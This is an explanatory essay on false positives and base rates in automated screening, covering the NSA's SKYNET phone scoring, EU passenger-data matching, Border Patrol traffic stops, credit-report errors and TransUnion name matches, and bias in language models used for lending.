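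In the invented case, the first stage flags 90 plotters and about 10,000 innocent people. Suppose investigators check all of them with an independent method that flags 90 per cent of the plotters and 0.9 per cent of the innocent people, a likelihood ratio of 100. That leaves 81 plotters and 90 innocent people, and precision rises from 0.9 to about 47 per cent. The likelihood ratios of independent stages multiply (*Agentic Security*, 2026), here to 90,000. The sensitivities multiply too, so the agency now misses 19 plotters instead of 10.

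Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, simulated a system that scored people in two stages. The simulated population was divided into groups of five, with links both within and between groups. In 2 per cent of the groups, every member was a target. The first stage scored each person separately. The second averaged each person's score with those of the people linked to them, which usually lowered an innocent person's high score because most of their contacts had low scores. The second stage was more accurate than the first at every threshold. In another version, the system collected information about links only for the highest-scoring 2 per cent and the people around them. This was somewhat less accurate, but it required complete records for only about 10 per cent of the population.

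This answers the claim that a screening system must judge everyone once, using all their data. It is much weaker evidence that such a system could find terrorists. Targets were 2,000 times as common in the simulation as in the invented case, and complete records for 10 per cent of 10 million people would still cover a million. Jensen and colleagues point out that the method gives almost no advantage against someone who acts alone, and that plotters who know about it can avoid contacting one another.

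They also warn that the first stage may make the same mistake about a whole group. If it wrongly flags an aid worker because of her trips to a conflict zone, it will probably flag her colleagues too. Checking her contacts would then seem to confirm the suspicion.

Even a small overlap between the errors of the two stages can sharply reduce precision. Suppose the second check in the invented case repeats the first stage's mistake for 5 per cent of the 10,000 innocent people, and works as before for everyone else. It confirms those 500 people and about 86 other innocent people, along with the 81 plotters. Its likelihood ratio falls from 100 to about 15, and precision falls from 47 to 12 per cent. Having an analyst reread the phone records that produced the flag is therefore a poor second check. Evidence from a different source is better, but it may not exist. For polygraph screening, the National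 Research Council found no second-stage test, short of a full investigation, that was known to be more accurate than the polygraph itself.

A second check can also do harm. In the invented case, about 10,000 innocent people have to go through it, and the better precision at the end doesn't undo any harm it has done them. Checking existing records may do them little harm. But the Child Benefit claimants whom HMRC flagged lost their payments before anyone had checked their cases, and the National Research Council describes how several hundred unresolved polygraph results at the CIA once left officers effectively suspended, some for years.

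Finally, officials may not check every flag. EU law on passenger data requires a person to review every automated match, but Wernick and colleagues object that the law relies on this review without dealing with the number of false positives a low base rate produces. If investigators in the invented case had time to check only nine in ten flagged people and treated the rest as confirmed, the agency would act against about 82 plotters and 1,080 innocent people, a precision of 7 per cent.

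## Scoring people from phone records, travel data and bank records

The example of an agency looking for 100 plotters among 10 million people was hypothetical. Real security agencies seldom publish the numbers needed for the same calculation, so outsiders depend on leaks, parliamentary questions and lawsuits. The most detailed leak is a set of US National Security Agency (NSA) slides about SKYNET, the programme that scored people in Pakistan from their phone records. Edward Snowden leaked the slides, and The Intercept published them in 2015.

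### Seven phones among 55 million

In *SKYNET* (2012), NSA analysts looked for couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's leaders. They already knew of seven phones that such couriers used, and they wanted to find others that "behave similarly". They worked from metadata, which show when and where someone uses a phone but not what anyone says. They scored about 55 million phones that the agency had seen in Pakistan and nowhere else except Afghanistan, rather than tracing calls from the seven known phones to new suspects.

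For each phone they calculated 80 features, such as the average number of incoming calls a day and the number of cell sites the phone had used. The couriers' phones had used more cell sites than a typical Pakistani phone, which suggested their owners travelled more.

The analysts first averaged the couriers' features and scored every other phone by how close its features were to that average. This worked badly, because catching half of the couriers meant also flagging 20 per cent of all other phones, or 43 per cent if the method used only outgoing activity.

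They then trained a *random forest*, a model that builds many decision trees from random samples of the training data and combines their votes into a score. As examples of innocent people, they used 100,000 phones picked at random, assuming that none belonged to a courier. That assumption does little harm, because even if 1,000 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers, the sample would contain only about two of them.

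The random forest identified half of the couriers while flagging 0.18 per cent of the random phones, a likelihood ratio of about 280, compared with about 4 for COMPAS. To get more examples, the analysts searched NSA reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in them and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. Adding these phones to the training data cut the false positive rate to 0.008 per cent and raised the likelihood ratio to about 6,250. The slides don't show that anyone had confirmed who owned the extra phones, so a frequent traveller who was only mentioned in a report could have been used as an example of a courier.

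### How many phones the model would wrongly flag

The slides do not give the number of couriers in Pakistan, so the table tries two guesses.

| | False positive rate 0.18% | False positive rate 0.008% |
|---|---|---|
| Phones wrongly flagged, out of 55 million | 99,000 | 4,400 |
| Precision if there were 100 courier phones | 0.05% | 1.1% |
| Precision if there were 1,000 courier phones | 0.5% | 10% |

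Some press reports put the number of innocent people wrongly flagged at 15,000. That figure seems to come from applying the lower rate to the whole population of Pakistan, which Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* gives as about 182 million. The result is 14,560 people, but the NSA scored only 55 million phones.

The 4,400 is a rough figure, because 0.008 per cent of 100,000 test phones is only eight phones. Another random sample could easily have produced four or fifteen, which would mean about 2,000 or 8,000 wrong flags across the country. The sensitivity is even less certain. The model found four of seven couriers' phones, so the true share it would find could be anywhere from about 18 to 90 per cent.

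The analysts also never said that they would flag every phone above this threshold. Catching half of the couriers was a convenient point for comparing models. When they ran the model on all 55 million phones, they looked at the 500 with the highest scores. The NSA was already monitoring 21 of these, whereas a random 500 would have included fewer than one on average. The analysts took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

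The number of existing targets near the top is some evidence that the model worked, because a random ranking would have put fewer there. But a phone that the NSA monitors does not necessarily belong to a courier, and the agency may have chosen some of these targets because of the same travel habits that raised a phone's score in the model. Nobody outside the agency knows who owned the other 479 phones.

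### A reporter who travelled like a courier

Among phones that had been to both Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. The analysts made a slide about him that lists him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood, which he denied, and as an employee of Al Jazeera.

Nextgov points out that Zaidan often travelled to conflict areas to report. If the memberships on the slide were false, his case clearly shows over-generalisation from accurate phone records. The model could hardly have learned to tell a reporter from a courier, because metadata do not record anyone's profession and a random sample of 100,000 phones would contain few war reporters, if any.

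The analysts presented Zaidan's score as a finding. If they already believed that he belonged to al-Qaeda, a high score would have seemed to confirm both that belief and the model, even though a reporter who covered the group would have scored just as high.

### Whether the NSA tested the model properly

The best-known criticism of SKYNET comes from Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which published Lum's defence of the Oakland study. Popular Science's *Can The NSA’s Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* quotes his objection that the NSA had very few known terrorists with which to train and test a model. He also objects that if the analysts tested the model on the same records they had used to train it, their assessment of its accuracy was worthless.

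According to the slides, the analysts tested the model on courier phones it had not been trained on. They left out one of the seven phones, trained the model on the other six, checked how highly it scored the missing phone, and repeated this for each phone. This is a standard method when examples are scarce. The Popular Science article that reports Ball's criticism also describes this method, but does not point out that it answers part of the criticism.

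The slides do not show whether the analysts kept some of the 100,000 random phones back for testing. A random forest tends to give low scores to examples that were labelled as innocent in its training data. If the analysts used the same phones for training and testing, the false positive rate among the other 54.9 million phones would be higher than 0.18 or 0.008 per cent, perhaps much higher.

Ball's first objection is valid. The seven examples were pairs of phone numbers and SIM cards, and one person may have used several, so there may have been fewer than the seven known terrorists described in press reports. All seven belonged to the network around al-Qaeda's leaders, and when the analysts sorted phones by their 80 features, the couriers' phones mostly ended up close together. The test therefore measures how well the model finds another phone from the same network. A courier for a different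 group, with different habits, might get a low score.

What happened to people with high scores is unknown. Ars Technica, which first published Ball's criticism, suggested that the scores might have helped select drone strike targets. Popular Science argued that the US government cannot have treated every match as a threat, since American strikes had killed 3,994 people in Pakistan since 2004, far fewer than 99,000. The slides suggest a milder use, as a list of people to look into next, because the analysts reported finding many phones with interesting travel patterns that the NSA was not yet monitoring. They also called their results preliminary, and the agency may have changed or dropped the programme since.

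### Two ways to match a passenger

European governments screen air passengers more openly, under a 2016 EU directive. Airlines send their booking records, known as passenger name records (PNR), to each country's passenger information unit. The records cover 19 categories of data, including names, means of payment and identity documents.

The unit can compare passengers with police databases of wanted people and of objects such as stolen passports, and also with patterns, which the directive calls "pre-determined criteria". The patterns are secret, but Wernick and colleagues gave examples in their Finnish survey of what they might contain: a last-minute booking, payment in cash, an unusually long or expensive route, or no baggage.

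A wrong database match is usually a case of mistaken identity, which a border officer can settle by looking at a passport. When a pattern match is wrong, the passenger really did book late and pay in cash, and the error is to over-generalise from those facts. Pattern matching is the part of the system that resembles SKYNET, although people write the criteria and the computer only applies them.

### Germany's figures for 2025

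Germany publishes more about its system than EU law requires because Left Party members of parliament keep asking about it. The latest reply from the federal government (Bundesregierung), *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), contains the following figures.

| | Number in 2025 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Records received | 627,904,616 | Airlines may send several for one passenger on one flight |
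| Passengers | 176,893,553 | Frequent flyers count more than once |
| Database matches | 242,427 | Cases, each of which may contain several hits |
| Pattern matches | 4,615 | Cases |
| Passed on after a human check | 100,406 | Cases |
| Passed on because of an object | 76,204 | Referrals based on object alerts |
| Measures against persons | 12,819 | Officers met the passenger and confirmed the identity |

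Staff at the passenger information unit check every match before they tell the border police or customs about it. They rejected about 147,000 of the 247,000 cases, or 59 per cent. The rejected cases amounted to less than 0.1 per cent of all passengers.

The remaining steps are harder to compare. Dividing the 12,819 measures by the 100,406 cases gives 13 per cent, but this is not the system's precision, because most referrals concerned objects and the government has not evaluated what came of them. Subtracting those 76,204 referrals leaves about 24,200 cases, and the measures would make up roughly half of these. This share is also uncertain, because staff may pass on up to five hits for one case, and the government does not explain whether the two figures use the same unit. The members of parliament who asked the questions also point out that many records belong to people who booked a flight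 and did not take it.

A confirmed match does not mean that the passenger was a terrorist or even a suspect. The largest group of measures, 5,408, followed requests for a targeted check. Another 2,848 concerned people whose address the authorities wanted to know, 2,549 were for police observation or a discreet check, and 458 were refusals of entry. The remaining 1,556 followed arrest alerts. The German government counts 982 arrests on entry and does not explain the difference, some of which may be people arrested as they left the country. It has no breakdown by type of crime.

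For patterns, the government has published only the number of cases, 4,615. Even if all of them were wrong, the false positive rate would be below 0.003 per cent, so the patterns must be quite narrow. But their precision is unknown, and could be as low as zero, because the government has not published how many cases passed the human check, how many passengers the police stopped, or whether any of those passengers had committed a crime.

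The system used to perform much worse. In the first months after Germany switched it on in 2018, human reviewers upheld only 277 of 94,098 hits, or 0.3 per cent, compared with about 41 per cent of cases in 2025. Part of the improvement may come from the change from counting single hits to counting cases, which may each include several hits, but this is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. New EU rules should reduce mistakes further by requiring airlines to also send data from the boarding process, which will help to verify the booking records.

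### What the police gain

The strongest evidence in the system's favour is the 982 arrests on entry it led to in 2025, which were of people the police already wanted. A judge or another authority had a reason to look for each of them before they booked a flight, so nobody was judging them by the record of a group. Amnesty International's definition of risk profiling would exclude these matches because it covers only people under no concrete suspicion.

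Investigators also search the stored records for particular suspects. They made 7,120 requests in 2025, and the unit found and supplied data for 4,580. These searches don't flag anyone, and they would still work if the government switched off the patterns.

It is unclear how many of the 982 the police would have caught anyway. Passengers from outside the Schengen area go through passport control, where officers can check many of the same databases. Flights within the area normally have no such control, so passenger records could add the most there, but the German federal government does not record arrests on those flights separately. It reports that a different check, based on data that airlines send before arrival on selected routes, produced 20,161 hits on people in the same year, but it does not show how far the two systems overlap.

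### *Ligue des droits humains*

The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights group, challenged Belgium's passenger-data law. In June 2022 the EU Court of Justice used the case to rule on the whole system, upholding the EU directive behind the law but interpreting it narrowly.

According to the judgment, staff who checked the automatic matches in 2018 and 2019 found that at least five out of every six people identified had been wrongly matched. Precision before the human check was therefore at most 17 per cent. The court held that the system's suitability depended essentially on the human check working properly, and it did not think the error rate made the system unsuitable.

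It therefore set conditions for that check. Staff may pass on a match only if they have a reasonable suspicion that the passenger is involved in terrorism or serious crime, and they must drop it if they have reason to believe the result is discriminatory. A passenger who learns of a further examination must be able to understand enough about how the criteria and the program work to decide whether to go to court, though the authorities need not reveal the criteria themselves.

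The court also ruled out self-learning systems that could change the criteria or their weights without human intervention. It further objected that people cannot effectively challenge a result that nobody can explain. This second objection would probably apply to a random forest like SKYNET's even if it were trained once and then frozen, because the votes of many trees do not give a reason that a passenger could dispute. Wernick and colleagues cite the view that a self-learning system might be lawful if it is explainable and people can intervene. The EU's AI Act of 2024 allows self-learning systems in law enforcement, but the researchers think the court's limits may take precedence.

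Their complaint that the law ignores the base rate applies to the court as well as to the directive. Under the directive, governments are meant to keep the number of wrongly identified people to a minimum, as if careful criteria could make it small. They cite an estimate that even a system with 99.9 per cent accuracy would produce 500,000 false positives a year across the EU. The court treated human review as the remedy, particularly for discrimination, although most of these errors would not involve discrimination. It also never defined a true positive. Governments do not have to report false positive rates under the directive.

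This criticism is fair about pattern matches but less so about database matches. The five-in-six figure results from rarity, so the judges had evidence of the problem even if they did not explain it. A human check can usually settle a database match. For a pattern match, staff need a reasonable suspicion from a source other than the pattern, and the court did not explain where they would find one.

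The judgment also limited which flights a country may screen. A country may screen every flight from outside the EU, but it may screen all flights within the EU only if it faces a genuine terrorist threat that is present or foreseeable. Otherwise it has to select particular routes, travel patterns or airports for which there are specific grounds. At the end of 2025, Germany was processing every incoming route from other EU countries and 235 outgoing ones. The German government says the flights within the EU that it matches against databases are chosen by risk assessment.

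### How many false alarms the public accepts

Wernick and colleagues ran the Finnish survey in April 2023. Half of the 1,550 respondents answered questions about air travel and half about ferries. Each respondent read a scenario in which a computer flagged some of 200 passengers. Police officers then examined the flagged passengers' personal information and found between zero and four criminals and between one and 30 innocent people. The respondent had to choose between catching criminals, even if it meant more false alarms, and protecting innocent passengers' privacy, even if it meant fewer alerts.

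The researchers counted a respondent who saw ten false alarms and chose security as accepting more than ten, and one who chose privacy as accepting fewer. From these answers they estimated an acceptable number of about 26 false alarms among 200 air passengers (12.9 per cent) and 22 among 200 ferry passengers (11.1 per cent). Their introduction gives the rates as 14.7 per cent for air travel and 9.7 per cent for sea travel, but the first is the estimate for women alone and the second is for men alone.

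These rates are very high compared with what existing systems produce. At a rate of 12.9 per cent, Germany would have had nearly 23 million false alarms in 2025, more than 150 times the number of cases that staff rejected. The researchers calculate that the EU would need capacity for about 140,000 manual checks a day.

The survey only weakly supports such a policy. Respondents did not have to name an acceptable number, and the estimate for air travel is close to 30 false alarms, the most that any respondent was shown. Someone who always puts security first would have given the same answer for three false alarms as for 30, and each such answer raises the estimate. Respondents also accepted about as many false alarms when the police had caught nobody as when they had caught four criminals, which suggests that they were expressing a general attitude rather than weighing harm against benefit.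 In the survey's scenario, the police always recognised the innocent passengers as innocent. Only 2.1 per cent of respondents described themselves as belonging to an ethnic group that faces discrimination in Finland, so the survey provides little evidence about the people most likely to worry about being flagged.

### Bank records and traffic stops

In the United States, Border Patrol units called Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams analyse people's financial activity and send the results to local police. The police then pull over drivers nobody suspects of a particular crime, according to 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026).

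Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* summarises the stop at the centre of that report. In May 2026 a sergeant stopped a man driving across Montana, giving an obstructed number plate as the reason. A Border Patrol analyst had searched restricted databases and found "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity", then looked at the man's criminal history and passed the information to the state highway patrol. Officers tested the driver's blood and charged him with driving under the influence, and prosecutors later charged him with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute it. In September the newsletter Uncovered Investigates (2026), in *The Highway Tip Sheet*, found no report of how the case had ended.

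If the drug charge is sound, the agency flagged him correctly. But one case cannot show how often such flags are right, and the cases that become public are not a fair sample, because a stop that leads to charges produces a court file. A driver whom the police search and release has no reason to think that a federal analyst picked him out, since the police mention only his number plate.

The agency will not reveal what financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. As of October 2026, it had not explained how it obtained the records, according to *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an analysis by the American privacy group EPIC. Reporters have found teams in two of the 20 Border Patrol sectors, Spokane on the Canadian border and Laredo on the Mexican one. It is unclear whether the teams use a risk score. The analyst may instead have applied a fixed rule or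 recognised a pattern from experience.

More is known about a related programme that uses cameras to read number plates. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes an algorithm that flags vehicles based on where they came from, where they are going and which route they took. In 2022 agents noticed that Alek Schott had driven from Houston to a town some 80 miles from the Mexican border, stayed overnight and driven back. He had gone there for a business meeting. At Border Patrol's request, sheriff's deputies stopped him, kept him at the roadside for more than an hour, searched his car and found nothing.

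In another case, local police in Texas stopped a driver who carried parcels to Mexico for a small trucking company. They found no contraband but arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he had thousands of dollars in cash. His supervisor explained that the money came from customers in Latino communities who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors brought no charges, and the company's owner estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees. The search should have corrected the first false positive, but officers drew a second general inference, that people with a lot of cash are criminals.

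A former Border Patrol official told Tau and Burke that the cameras are a more sophisticated version of what agents always did, developing hunches about smugglers' vehicles and routes. This defence is reasonable up to a point, since officers who stop cars on a hunch also stop innocent people and a good algorithm might stop fewer of them. It is unclear whether this one does. One former agent in California claimed that 85 per cent of his stops turned up contraband once he had learned which patterns to look for. Another former official, from a different sector, knew of no successful stop that relied on number-plate patterns alone. The deputy who searched Schott's car remarked that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers take to mean that most such searches find nothing.

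The agency says that its analysis helps identify threats and complies with the law, and that revealing its methods would endanger investigations and officers. Smugglers would gain little from knowing how many drivers the police stopped last year on Border Patrol's advice and how many of those were carrying drugs, though they could use a list of suspicious routes or payments.

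## Credit scoring: errors in files, thin files and mistaken identity

Lenders know much more than Border Patrol does about how well their flags work. A bank finds out within a few years whether a borrower repays, and a large bank sees a great many such outcomes. Credit scores therefore rest on far better evidence than scores for terrorism or smuggling, but lenders that use them still turn away many people who would have repaid.

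### From a credit file to a score

Credit bureaus collect records from lenders and keep a file on each borrower. The file lists the person's loans and cards, balances, missed payments, applications for new credit, and public records such as court judgments on debts. To build a score, a developer takes old files, checks which borrowers later fell at least 90 days behind on a loan, and fits a model that predicts this from the files. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) lists the five parts of a file that matter most: the number of accounts, the length of the history, past defaults, the share of available credit in use, and the mix of loan types. American scores leave out race, because the law forbids its use, and income, which lenders consider separately.

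The developer usually converts the predicted odds into points:

score = a + b × ln(odds of repayment)

In an invented example, a score of 660 means odds of 19 to 1 that a borrower will repay, or a 5 per cent risk of default, and every extra 40 points doubles the odds. A score of 700 then means a 2.6 per cent risk, and a score of 620 means 9.5 per cent.

A false positive in credit is someone who would have repaid but whom the lender refuses or charges more. Suppose ten people with a 10 per cent risk of default each borrow $1,000. One of them defaults and costs the lender $500. To recover that loss, the lender has to charge each of the nine who repay about $56 extra.

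Default is more common than terrorism, so an equally strong flag for it is right more often. The flag in the table of 1,000 people was right about 30 per cent of the time, at a base rate of 5 per cent. In the search for 100 plotters, it would be right about one time in 12,500. Lenders also have far more examples to learn from. The NSA's analysts started with seven couriers' phones, whereas Blattner and Nelson trained their own credit models on 364,979 mortgage applicants. Past missed payments are a better guide to future ones than travel habits are to terrorism. Among applicants with 10 to 14 accounts, the score that Blattner and Nelson studied had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.70 for COMPAS.

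Even so, most of the people a bank refuses may be good customers. In the German example, where the threshold is a 17 per cent risk of default, about 83 of every 100 applicants just above it would have repaid.

### Wrong entries

A score can also be too low because the file is wrong. In 2012 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a study of how often this happens. According to Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* (2013), 1,001 volunteers reviewed their reports from the three big credit bureaus with a researcher's help. They disputed whatever looked wrong, and the FTC had the company Fair Isaac recalculate the scores to measure the effect of the corrections.

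The FTC's *Reporting on credit reports* (2013) found that one in four volunteers identified an error that might affect their credit score, and one in five had an error that a bureau corrected. Slightly more than one in ten saw their score change, and about one in twenty saw it change by more than 25 points.

On the invented scale, a woman with a correct score of 670 has a default risk of about 4.2 per cent. If a wrong entry lowers her score by 25 points to 645, her apparent risk rises to 6.4 per cent. A bank that refuses anyone whose apparent risk is 5 per cent or above would turn her down because of the error.

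The credit industry saw the same results as good news. PR Newswire's *FTC Report Confirms Credit Reports Are Accurate*, an industry release, cites a government finding that only 1.3 to 3.9 per cent of consumers dispute anything in their files, and an earlier study in which errors lowered scores less than 1 per cent of the time. The low dispute rate is weak evidence of accuracy, because people seldom read their own files, and a quarter of the FTC's volunteers found possible errors once they did. The FTC's figures have weaknesses too, because volunteers may differ from other borrowers and a bureau may delete a correct entry just because the lender does not confirm it. In a follow-up study, the FTC found that most people with an unresolved dispute still believed their report was wrong.

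Consumers sent the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about 6,635,400 complaints in 2025, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). That was more than double the 2024 total, and 88 per cent concerned credit or consumer reporting, according to Orrick's *CFPB reports complaint volume doubled in 2025* (2026). Goodwin's *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026) shows that monthly complaints about credit reporting rose from around 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025.

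The CFPB blames the nearly sevenfold rise in complaints in under three years on AI tools that file complaints on people's behalf and firms that try to raise customers' scores by disputing accurate entries, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*. Errors in credit files are very unlikely to have risen that much. The agency has called its system "overwhelmed by fictitious claims", but it also has a reason to want fewer complaints. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) reports a proposal to cut its complaints staff by 40 per cent from the level at the start of 2025. The complaint totals cannot replace a study like the FTC's, because nobody checked each complaint against the facts.

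### A name on a terrorist list

TransUnion's name-only alerts linked accurate records to the wrong people, and one of these alerts reached Sergio Ramirez's car dealer. In 2002, the company began selling lenders a service that checked names against a US Treasury list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. At first, its supplier's software accepted similar names as well as identical ones. For every other kind of record, such as a tax lien, TransUnion also compared another detail, such as an address or date of birth.

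Sandra Cortez, born in May 1944, waited hours at a car dealership because TransUnion's software matched her with Sandra Cortes Quintero, born in June 1971. She sued TransUnion in 2005, and a jury awarded her $800,000, which the judge cut to $150,000. An appeal court upheld the verdict in 2010, and the Treasury warned the company that year that a product without basic checks could harm innocent people. After the appeal, TransUnion required names to match exactly and described the result as a "potential match", but it still did not compare dates of birth.

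The exact-match rule cut the false positive rate from about 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, according to a federal appeal court's opinion in a later case, *Ramirez v. TransUnion LLC* (Ninth Circuit, 2020). If 0.5 per cent is the share of innocent people flagged, a million credit checks would still produce about 5,000 false alerts. Even if ten people on the list were among the million and the software caught them all, only about 0.2 per cent of its alerts would be correct. TransUnion could not show that any alert it had sold was correct.

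In February 2011 Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in Dublin, California, with his wife and father-in-law. After the couple had chosen a car and agreed terms, the dealer ran a credit check. The salesman then told Ramirez that he was on a terrorist list and refused to sell him the car. The credit report gave birth dates for the two listed men whose names matched his, one in 1951 and the other in the 1960s. Ramirez was born in 1976, so the salesman could have cleared him by comparing the dates, but he would not check further. Ramirez's wife bought the car in her own name.

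When Ramirez phoned TransUnion, its staff repeatedly told him there was no alert on his file. The company then posted him a copy of his report that omitted the alert, followed by a separate letter about the possible match that did not explain how to dispute it. He cancelled a family holiday abroad and consulted a lawyer. TransUnion removed the alert after he asked it to in writing.

Ramirez sued in 2012 on behalf of the 8,185 people to whom TransUnion had sent such a letter between January and July 2011. The group included only people who had asked for their own files during those seven months, so the total number of people with a false alert was probably much larger. The jury awarded each member of the group about $7,337, more than $60 million in all, and the Ninth Circuit reduced the total to about $40 million.

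In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that most of the group could not recover damages. Its opinion, published by FindLaw, holds that a person can claim damages in federal court only for a concrete harm, even if a company has broken a law that Congress passed to protect that person. Both sides had agreed before trial that TransUnion sent the reports of 1,853 members to potential lenders during the seven months. The majority compared these members' injury to defamation, which requires somebody to publish a false statement. It compared the other 6,332 files to a defamatory letter left unsent in a desk drawer.

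The 6,332 plaintiffs argued that their alerts might still reach a lender. The majority answered that a risk of future harm alone does not justify damages, and that there was no evidence that these people knew about their alerts. The plaintiffs also argued that lenders had probably seen many of the alerts outside the seven months, because people usually ask for their files when they are about to borrow. The majority called this a serious argument but held that the plaintiffs should have proved it at trial. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the four dissenters, objected that Congress had given consumers a right to accurate files and had decided that breaches deserved compensation.

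TransUnion settled in 2022 for $9 million. According to the Northern District of California's *Order Re* (2022), 147 members of the group of 6,332 qualified for a share by proving that their alert had reached a third party during the seven months. The agreed figure of 1,853 had therefore left out at least some people whose alerts had reached a third party. Each successful claimant was due more than $2,200.

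Name matching may also burden some ethnic groups more than others, because common surnames produce more false matches than rare ones. The UC Berkeley Center for Consumer Law and Economic Justice (2021) and two other organisations argued in a brief to the court that matching on names alone burdens people of colour more.

### Thin files

Credit files without errors can still contain too little information. *The Determinants of Credit Access in the United States* reports median US credit scores of 743 for white people, 768 for Asian people, 671 for Hispanic people and 604 for Black people, with gaps that appear before the age of 30. These figures do not show who suffers more false positives, because a lower score can be accurate. Blattner and Nelson asked whether scores predict default equally well for everyone.

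"How Costly is Noise?" combined TransUnion files on 50 million anonymous consumers from 2009 to 2017 with property records and marketing data. Refused applicants have no repayment record on the loan they sought, so the study checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as a card or a car loan, in the next two years. The AUC of the score it tested, VantageScore 3.0, was 7 per cent lower for ethnic minority applicants than for others, and 9 per cent lower for the poorest quarter of applicants. Under Phelps's model, a less accurate score makes the lender's estimate depend more on the group average, which hurts safe borrowers in these groups and helps risky ones.

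Blattner and Nelson tested whether the model caused the gap in accuracy, as in the earlier example of military families, where a separate model would have corrected the mistake. They built their own models, ranging from a simple regression to machine learning with 219 facts from each file. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight in a single model noticeably narrowed the gap, apparently because the same facts predict default in much the same way for everybody.

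Differences in the files themselves explained much more. The score's AUC was 0.72 for people with only one or two accounts, compared with 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Default is also harder to predict for people who have defaulted before. AUC was 0.72 for those who had once been at least 90 days late and 0.82 for those who had never defaulted.

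The researchers sorted applicants into nine types of file, according to how much history they contained, whether they included a mortgage and how serious any past default was. Minority and low-income applicants more often had the types of file that predict poorly for anyone. This difference accounted for 46 per cent of the accuracy gap for minority applicants and 53 per cent of the gap for low-income applicants. The researchers describe the calculation as rough.

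Most of the remaining gap was among people who had never defaulted. One possible reason is that their incomes are less stable, so a first default is harder to foresee. Another is that they borrow from payday lenders, which often do not report to the main bureaus. Blattner and Nelson tested the second explanation by adding payday-loan records from a specialist bureau to their models, but the gap did not shrink. Lenders often propose alternative data of this sort as a remedy for thin files. The test is evidence against using payday-loan records, though records of rent or bank balances might work better.

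To estimate the effect of the missing information, Blattner and Nelson used the fact that American banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their lending to local communities. The extra borrowers are people a bank would otherwise narrowly refuse. If they default much more often than the average borrower, the bank's information must be good at separating applicants. From this and other evidence, they estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Making the scores equally precise would reduce the gap in mortgage approvals by about half. Nearly half of the additional approvals for minority applicants would go to people whose true risk already made them worth lending to.

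These estimates depend on some guesswork about who belongs to which group. The researchers inferred ethnicity from names and addresses, and took income from a credit bureau's estimates.

Thin files also perpetuate themselves, because people cannot build a record of repayment if lenders refuse them. One remedy is for lenders to make experimental loans to some of these people. Blattner told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that some financial technology companies already do this.

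### Richer models

Machine learning could still change who gets a loan and at what price, even if it does not close the gap in accuracy. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022), in *Predictably Unequal?*, predicted defaults on US mortgages with both a traditional regression and machine learning, then used a simple model of the credit market to estimate how lenders would respond. A more flexible model can affect groups differently, either by finding complicated patterns in the permitted data that a regression misses or by combining permitted facts to infer a characteristic, such as race, that the lender has left out.

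An invented example shows how the new predictions can help and harm the same group. Suppose an old model gives 100 white and 100 Black applicants a default risk of 6 per cent each. A better model gives half of the 200 applicants a risk of 3 per cent and the other half 9 per cent. The safer half contains 60 white and 40 Black applicants. A bank that refuses anyone at 5 per cent or above would reject all 200 under the old model but accept the safer half under the new one, so both groups gain, but white applicants gain more. A bank that lends to all 200 and sets interest rates by risk will charge Black borrowers more on average than before, because their average predicted risk has risen from 6 to 6.6 per cent.

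Fuster and his co-authors found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and that differences in interest rates grew both between groups and within them. Yet more people in every group would probably get a mortgage, according to a summary by the research organisation FinRegLab. Blattner and Nelson cite an earlier version of the study as a warning that machine learning can lower approval rates for disadvantaged groups, but Fuster and his co-authors report in a VoxEU column that these groups benefit in decisions about whether to grant a loan. Those who lose out are mainly people who would have got a mortgage anyway and now pay more for it.

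### Language models as loan officers

*Social Group Bias in AI Finance* (2025) tested how five large language models, the technology behind chatbots, would set interest rates for loan applicants whose race was stated in the prompt. When the prompt gave few other details, three of the models produced a racial gap at least as large as the 13.1 basis points (0.131 percentage points) that an earlier study had found in real mortgages. On a $300,000 loan, 13.1 basis points is about $390 a year. When a longer prompt added facts such as income and existing debts, four of the five models produced a larger gap than that study had found after taking such facts into account.

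A lender has no good reason to give a model an applicant's race, but it may well give it the name. For *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the name, which was typical of Black Americans in one and of white Americans in the other. They had Gemma 3, an openly available Google model with 12 billion parameters, approve or refuse each application. It approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with one set of names and 27.13 per cent with the other, a difference of about two applications. The two sets of names still produced different patterns inside the model, and the researchers could reverse many decisions by artificially strengthening those patterns.

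The two studies don't contradict each other, because they used different models and prompts, and a name signals race less clearly than stating it does. A model can approve groups at equal rates and still predict default poorly. Tripathy and Buckmann point out that language models usually do worse than established credit models on tables of financial data. Lenders are more likely to use language models to extract information from documents such as payslips and bank statements.

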